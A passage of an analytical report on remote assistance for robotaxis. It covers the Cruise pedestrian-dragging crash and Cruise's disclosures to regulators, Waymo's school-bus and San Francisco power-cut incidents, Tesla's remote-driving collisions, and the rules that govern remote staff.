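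A second wrong diagnosis ended the drag. The woman's leg was in the way of one rear wheel, so that wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. According to Luu's *cruise report*, a set of notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software attributed the difference to a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car, which took three seconds. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

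### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. They did not supervise each car continuously, so they had to connect to this one after the crash.

| Time | What the car sent and what people did |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m., within seconds | The car sends a three-second clip with sound |
| 9:29 p.m., within about five seconds | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound, according to Koopman |
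| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a silent 14-second clip that shows the collision but not the drag |
| 9:37 p.m. | Emergency responders use the car's link to ask remote staff to keep it still |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise's incident team rates the crash as minor |
| 10:17 p.m. | More contractors reach the scene, and one photographs a trail of blood |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raises the rating to major |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video is ready, but nobody receives a notification |
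| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues about the second movement |

Nobody in Arizona could have intervened before the car moved again, because it had stopped for only 0.05 seconds and did not wait for approval. The sources disagree about whether anyone connected while it was still moving. Koopman says someone did, but Luu quotes a message from Cruise's chief operating officer saying that the car had moved "before RA [remote assistance] connection".

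The staff had almost no chance to help even if Koopman is right. Exponent reports that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. If an operator had connected after five seconds, understood the scene at once and taken 1.5 seconds to send a stop command, the command would have left Arizona at 6.5 seconds. The software had already begun to stop the car at 5.8 seconds. A slightly earlier connection or a harder stop might have shortened the drag, but could not have prevented it.

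It is less clear what the staff understood. About a week later, one operator told a Cruise interviewer that they had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard bumps. Another said that the car "was already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel had only the interviewer's notes, because one operator declined to speak to the firm and the other did not reply.

Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes support a weaker conclusion, that one operator knew the car had hit someone and another saw it moving. Neither remark shows that the speaker knew the pedestrian was underneath. By 9:37, however, responders were asking the team to keep the car still while they freed her. The remote staff together then had enough information to suspect that the car had dragged her, though perhaps no one person had all of it.

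They nevertheless described the crash as a "minor collision", and the incident team based its 9:49 rating on that description. The team couldn't see the error from the 14-second clip, because it ended before the car pulled over. It did show the Nissan hitting the woman first, which managers were eager to prove to the press.

The remote centre's data contained evidence of the drag from the first moments after the crash. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, opened that data more than six hours later. He saw that the car had stopped almost level with the Nissan and then moved forward another one or two car lengths. Quinn Emanuel found no other Cruise employee who had looked at the data by then. The people investigating the crash that night apparently never called the remote contractors, who were not Cruise employees.

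### What managers told regulators

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, its managers knew more than the remote staff had known. More than 100 employees had learned that the car dragged the pedestrian, and senior leaders had discussed it that morning. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself".

The video had no sound and nine camera views, only one of which showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Poor internet connections interrupted the video during meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings. When the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon, they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

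NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise's written report left out the second movement. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the drag from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, although it did not interview any of them and could not determine which video the department had seen.

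Cruise also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The car had stopped for only 0.05 seconds before dragging the pedestrian. The communications team didn't know this when it wrote the statement, but it kept using that line after senior leaders knew about the drag.

### Checking the cause before the car moves

If the car had stayed still and sent the message "side collision, ready to pull over", the operator would have had a cause and a proposed recovery, both missing from "robot tipped". But the cause would have been wrong, and an operator who trusted it would have approved the same movement that dragged the pedestrian.

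The operator would have needed evidence that did not come from the faulty track to catch the error. The left camera showed the woman's legs. A picture from just before the impact, placed next to the current views, would have shown that a pedestrian had been in front of the car and was no longer visible, which should prompt anyone to look under the car. An operator searching nine small pictures might still miss the legs, so the software should have enlarged the view from the camera nearest the impact.

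This takes time, so the car has to wait. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

Such waits would probably be rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a review of 2,759 Cruise reports, including 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions. The rule would also apply when a car hit a traffic cone, since the software treated small objects as possible people, but having a few cars wait after hitting cones is better than dragging someone.

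### When stopping does harm

When a driverless car can't safely continue, it aims for a state engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading because, as Koopman explains, the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky choice. The Cruise robotaxi pulled over in an attempt to reach such a condition.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping or pulling over caused trouble. After a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until responders steered it away by hand. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked the narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over but still partly blocked traffic, including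 on a ramp.

These cases show that stopping is not always safe, but they can't show how often it does harm. Tandon and colleagues chose incidents that had gone wrong, mostly from news reports and public hearings, and did not count the stops that went well. They also describe a car that pinned a pedestrian under a tyre, and blame its sudden stop for making the harm worse. If they mean the San Francisco crash, they are mistaken, because the further harm came when the car moved again after stopping.

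The final stop left a wheel on the woman's leg, and firefighters needed heavy rescue tools to free her, but they still wanted the car to stay where it was. After a car has hit someone, staying still is the better default, because it is better to block a lane temporarily than to risk an injury that can't be undone. The car in Austin should have moved, because it had apparently hit nobody and an ambulance needed the road. An operator therefore needs to know what is under and around the car, and who needs the space it occupies.

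Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. This is plausible, but the North Beach incident can't be the original reason, because the recalled collision software dated from October 2021.

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would have one every ten months to eight years. A company that plans to run a large fleet has to expect crashes like the 2023 one, which Cruise's chief executive called an "edge case" the day after it happened.

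According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Neither recall report explains how. The update may have located the impact more accurately, which would correct this particular mistake. Or it may have made the car remain stopped after more kinds of collision, which would also protect people when the software made a different mistake.

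Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to add it to the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to service. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and no cars were using its software to drive on public roads.

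## Remote assistance for Waymo and Tesla robotaxis

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car because it had hit someone, but remote staff for the robotaxis now on the road usually connect because a car has sent a request for help. If the request includes a specific question, they know more than the quarry operator did, but they may have only seconds to learn anything else.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle advice or information while the vehicle drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistance and says it has never used remote driving. Tesla uses both. The two companies' fullest accounts of these practices are in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies in February 2026. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with a letter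 from Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks.

### Who answers when a car needs help

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for help | The car | The car or a passenger |
| Can staff drive the car? | No | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | Undisclosed |
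| Cars | About 3,000 (February 2026) | About 26 active in Texas (June 2026) |
| Typical one-way delay on the link | 0.15 seconds from the US, 0.25 from abroad | Undisclosed |

Waymo's staffing and fleet figures come from its post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026). The count of Tesla's cars comes from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), which cites a tracking website.

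Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. Assistants answer requests from the cars rather than each watching a group of 43. Software passes each request to a free assistant with the right training, who answers it and then waits for a request from another car. The simplest requests require the assistant to check whether a car is clean or still has someone in it, while harder ones require a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

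Waymo's assistants don't watch a car for hours, so they avoid the passivity that slowed the students in the 1995 experiment. But they also start without any picture of the situation. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues argued in *Updating Our Understanding of Situation Awareness in Relation to Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that a remote operator may have to build SA from scratch, unlike a driver who has been in the car all along.

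All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo's staffing does limit how much time its assistants can spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides about 400,000 paid rides a week, so its assistants could spend an average of 106 seconds on each ride if they were never idle. That limit rules out people secretly driving the cars through whole journeys. But it doesn't show that requests are rare, because if a typical request takes 20 seconds, there is time for five on every ride.

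Tesla's staff can do more to the car. According to Tesla's letter, they can nudge it a short way forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems, or change its route. If all else fails, they can drive it remotely, with software limiting the speed to 10 mph. They can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (Tesla gives both conditions).

### A question about a school bus

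The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, is the clearest public record of a single request for remote assistance. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on an undivided street. A school bus on the other side had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus showing these signals.

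The Waymo car stopped before any other vehicle did. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past on the Waymo's side of the road.

Waymo's assistants can see live and recorded video from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The NTSB hasn't published what this assistant had on screen or how long they took to answer. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to answer, including the delay on the link, is "a matter of seconds".

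The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

### What a narrow question leaves out

A remote assistant can answer a narrow question within seconds. Here the assistant knew from the question which object to look at and which feature of it mattered, and didn't need to know where the car was going, how fast it could pull away or what the traffic behind it was doing. Of the three levels of SA, the assistant needed only the first two, perceiving the signals and understanding what they meant, while the car handled the third, projecting what would happen next.

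But the question combined two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. If the assistant meant the first, the car's own view of a large yellow bus might have exposed the mistake. However, the car could not determine from "No" alone which one the assistant meant.

The question also left out what the car would do with the answer, which in effect gave it permission to drive past children boarding a bus. An assistant who read "I will pass this bus unless its stop arms are out. Are they out?" would know what a mistake could lead to and might look longer. The extra words would take a second or two to read.

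The reason for the assistant's mistake is unknown. Four cars had already passed the bus, which could have made it look as if traffic was free to go. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations seem unlikely, because Waymo's Michigan staff work under American licensing and the usual delay from the United States is 0.15 seconds, far shorter than the time a bus takes to load. A frozen or blurred picture is still possible.

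Waymo and the other companies say that their software will reject unsafe advice. This is convincing for advice that the car can check against its own sensors, such as a suggested path. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following a remote assistant's path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. The claim is less convincing when the assistant is answering a question from the car, because the car sends questions when its own information is doubtful and so has less to check the answer against.

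The car can still weigh the answer against what it believed before. Suppose it was 90% sure that the bus was loading, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time (both figures are invented). A "No" is then either a wrong answer about a loading bus, with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, or a right answer about something else, with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The chance that the bus is loading is still

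0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.16.

A one-in-six chance is far too high when waiting takes only a minute. The car should stay put and ask a second person, whose independent "No" would lower the chance to about 0.4%. If the car's initial estimate had been only 50%, the first "No" would have lowered it to 2%. But two people's answers aren't independent if they look at the same blurred picture, so the second person should see a different view or a later one.

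This is the only Austin case in which the NTSB has reported that an assistant gave a wrong answer. The school district has reported several other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began, including one on 14 January on a route for pupils with special needs. The January incidents came after Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. Remote assistance may have played no part in most of these incidents, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them.

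Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is hard to know how many human violations go unrecorded. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. The dates give firmer support to his complaint that Waymo announced fixes that didn't work.

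### When Tesla's staff drove the car

Tesla has told NHTSA about three collisions in which a remote operator was driving.

| When and where | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car wouldn't go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor wanted help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
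| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The damage was minor. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the January filing, mentions a scraped wing and tyre. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither Austin car had passengers.

Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, but that is true of any intervention in a crash report. Tesla doesn't publish how many times its staff have taken control, so readers can't tell whether there were three collisions in ten takeovers or three in 1,000.

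The filings do show the kind of mistake a remote driver can make. In each case the car had stopped, and the operator had to handle whatever the software couldn't. From an alert that the car won't go forward, an operator can't tell whether the software has lost its way, misread a shadow or correctly detected a fence. Driving on is a good recovery for the first two and a bad one for the third. The public accounts don't give the software's reason for stopping, so it is unclear whether either Austin operator overrode a sound decision. A message giving the reason would have helped the operator decide whether to drive at all.

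Both Austin cars also had a safety monitor on board who could see outside directly. But the remote driver had to judge the kerb, the fence and the barricade through cameras, and had the same trouble with depth and scale as rescue-robot operators.

Delay on the link probably mattered less than what the operator could see, because an operator who doesn't see the barricade won't brake, however fast the link is. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels 1.2 metres in that time, and another six metres if the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the barricade and brake.

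The 10 mph limit reduces the harm from a collision but doesn't prevent it. A lower limit would leave more time to notice an obstacle, and a car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy it has at 2 mph. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a car stopped in a traffic lane on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training. Electrek compares the tool to the Houston rescue, but that car was on a quiet residential street, where Waymo's letter doesn't provide for using the tool.

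Remote driving is useful because a stuck car may otherwise have to stay in the road until somebody comes to fetch it. A month before the January collision, many cars in San Francisco needed help to move at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's account in the timeline below comes from its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026). The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

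| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's assistants climb well above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
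| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could evidently handle most of them. But when a car requested confirmation at a signal, it waited for the answer, and the answers came late. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that its software usually resolves a question before an assistant replies. That may be true of requests in general, but Waymo had set these cars to wait for the reply.

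A small excess of requests can cause a long delay. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds over a request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 a minute. At 150 a minute the queue grows by ten every minute, and after 28 minutes a car that joins it has to wait two minutes. A 15% rise in requests has turned a prompt service into one that blocks junctions, and the blocked traffic then gives other cars new reasons to ask for help. (Apart from the number of assistants, these figures are invented.)

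Two minutes is also California's threshold for a "stoppage event", a stop in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., though it says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest, up to 64 stops, ended when somebody fetched the car. These figures don't distinguish a three-minute stop from a forty-minute one.

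The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, and one of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff moved cars by hand in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city warns that its count is probably too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

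People on the street had the facts that Waymo's assistants needed. A paramedic behind a stopped car knew that it was holding up an ambulance, which an assistant could not have learned from a question about a traffic signal. But the hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had delayed both the assistants and the hotline.

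Hundreds of these questions had the same cause, so someone who knew about the power cut could have answered for all the cars. An assistant who saw only one dark signal could answer for only one car. Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in questions about dead signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send questions less often. These changes resemble the grouped alarms that might have helped Enbridge's controllers.

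Reducing the number of questions won't clear every jam. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who handles one car and then moves to another elsewhere can't easily work out that order.

### The companies' case and their critics

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it covers the whole service, so it should already include any serious crash that an assistant helped cause. It doesn't include an illegal pass that hits nobody or an ambulance that arrives late.

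Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide how often remote assistants step in because the number would show "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reports. The companies call the number a trade secret. It would be useful, but it would not be a simple measure of ability, because a cautious car that requests help at every dark traffic signal may be safer than one that proceeds when uncertain. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently continue without it. To judge the cars, outsiders would also need to know how many requests changed what a car did, a figure Waymo also keeps secret.

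Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests surged and nearly six hours after the first signals failed. The new alert supports his view, since it gives managers information they could have acted on that afternoon. But Waymo is also changing the software's rules for when cars send confirmation requests, so those rules were part of the problem.

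After the Cruise crash, he recommended that a car stay still until it is clear where everyone is, and this is also relevant to Waymo's design. Waymo's letter says that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. That would be dangerous if a person were under the car, unless the software checks for one first. A Waymo car that collided with a pupil in Santa Monica did the safer thing and stopped in its lane almost at once. The NTSB, which reported the stop, says that the pupil walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An assistant phoned 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

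### What the rules require of remote staff

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, so companies decide whom to hire, how long shifts last and how much delay to accept. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's spend about 7.5 hours at the desk. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and those assistants hold Philippine driving licences. May Mobility gave a worst-case delay of half a second, and Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

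These differences may matter less for remote assistance than Markey's report implies. The companies don't rely on assistants to avoid collisions, and a half-second delay matters little when a car has stopped to request help. The report's warning that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance is justified for remote driving. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance.

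California sets training requirements for remote staff, according to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which cites a state regulation. San Francisco wants regulators to also make companies write emergency plans, test them with city agencies, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

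The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also published a voluntary industry guide in 2023, which limits assistants to giving information and advice and covers their training. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, audited Waymo and confirmed that it followed the guide. The wrong answer in Austin came after the audit but doesn't discredit it, since trained people also make mistakes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, which is how Tesla's three collisions came to light. The order doesn't cover a remote assistant's wrong answer if no crash follows. In Austin, the bus had cameras, and the NTSB was already investigating cars that passed school buses. Companies log what their assistants do, but to find out how often assistants are wrong and why, regulators would need the question, the pictures on the screen, the answer and the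 car's next move.
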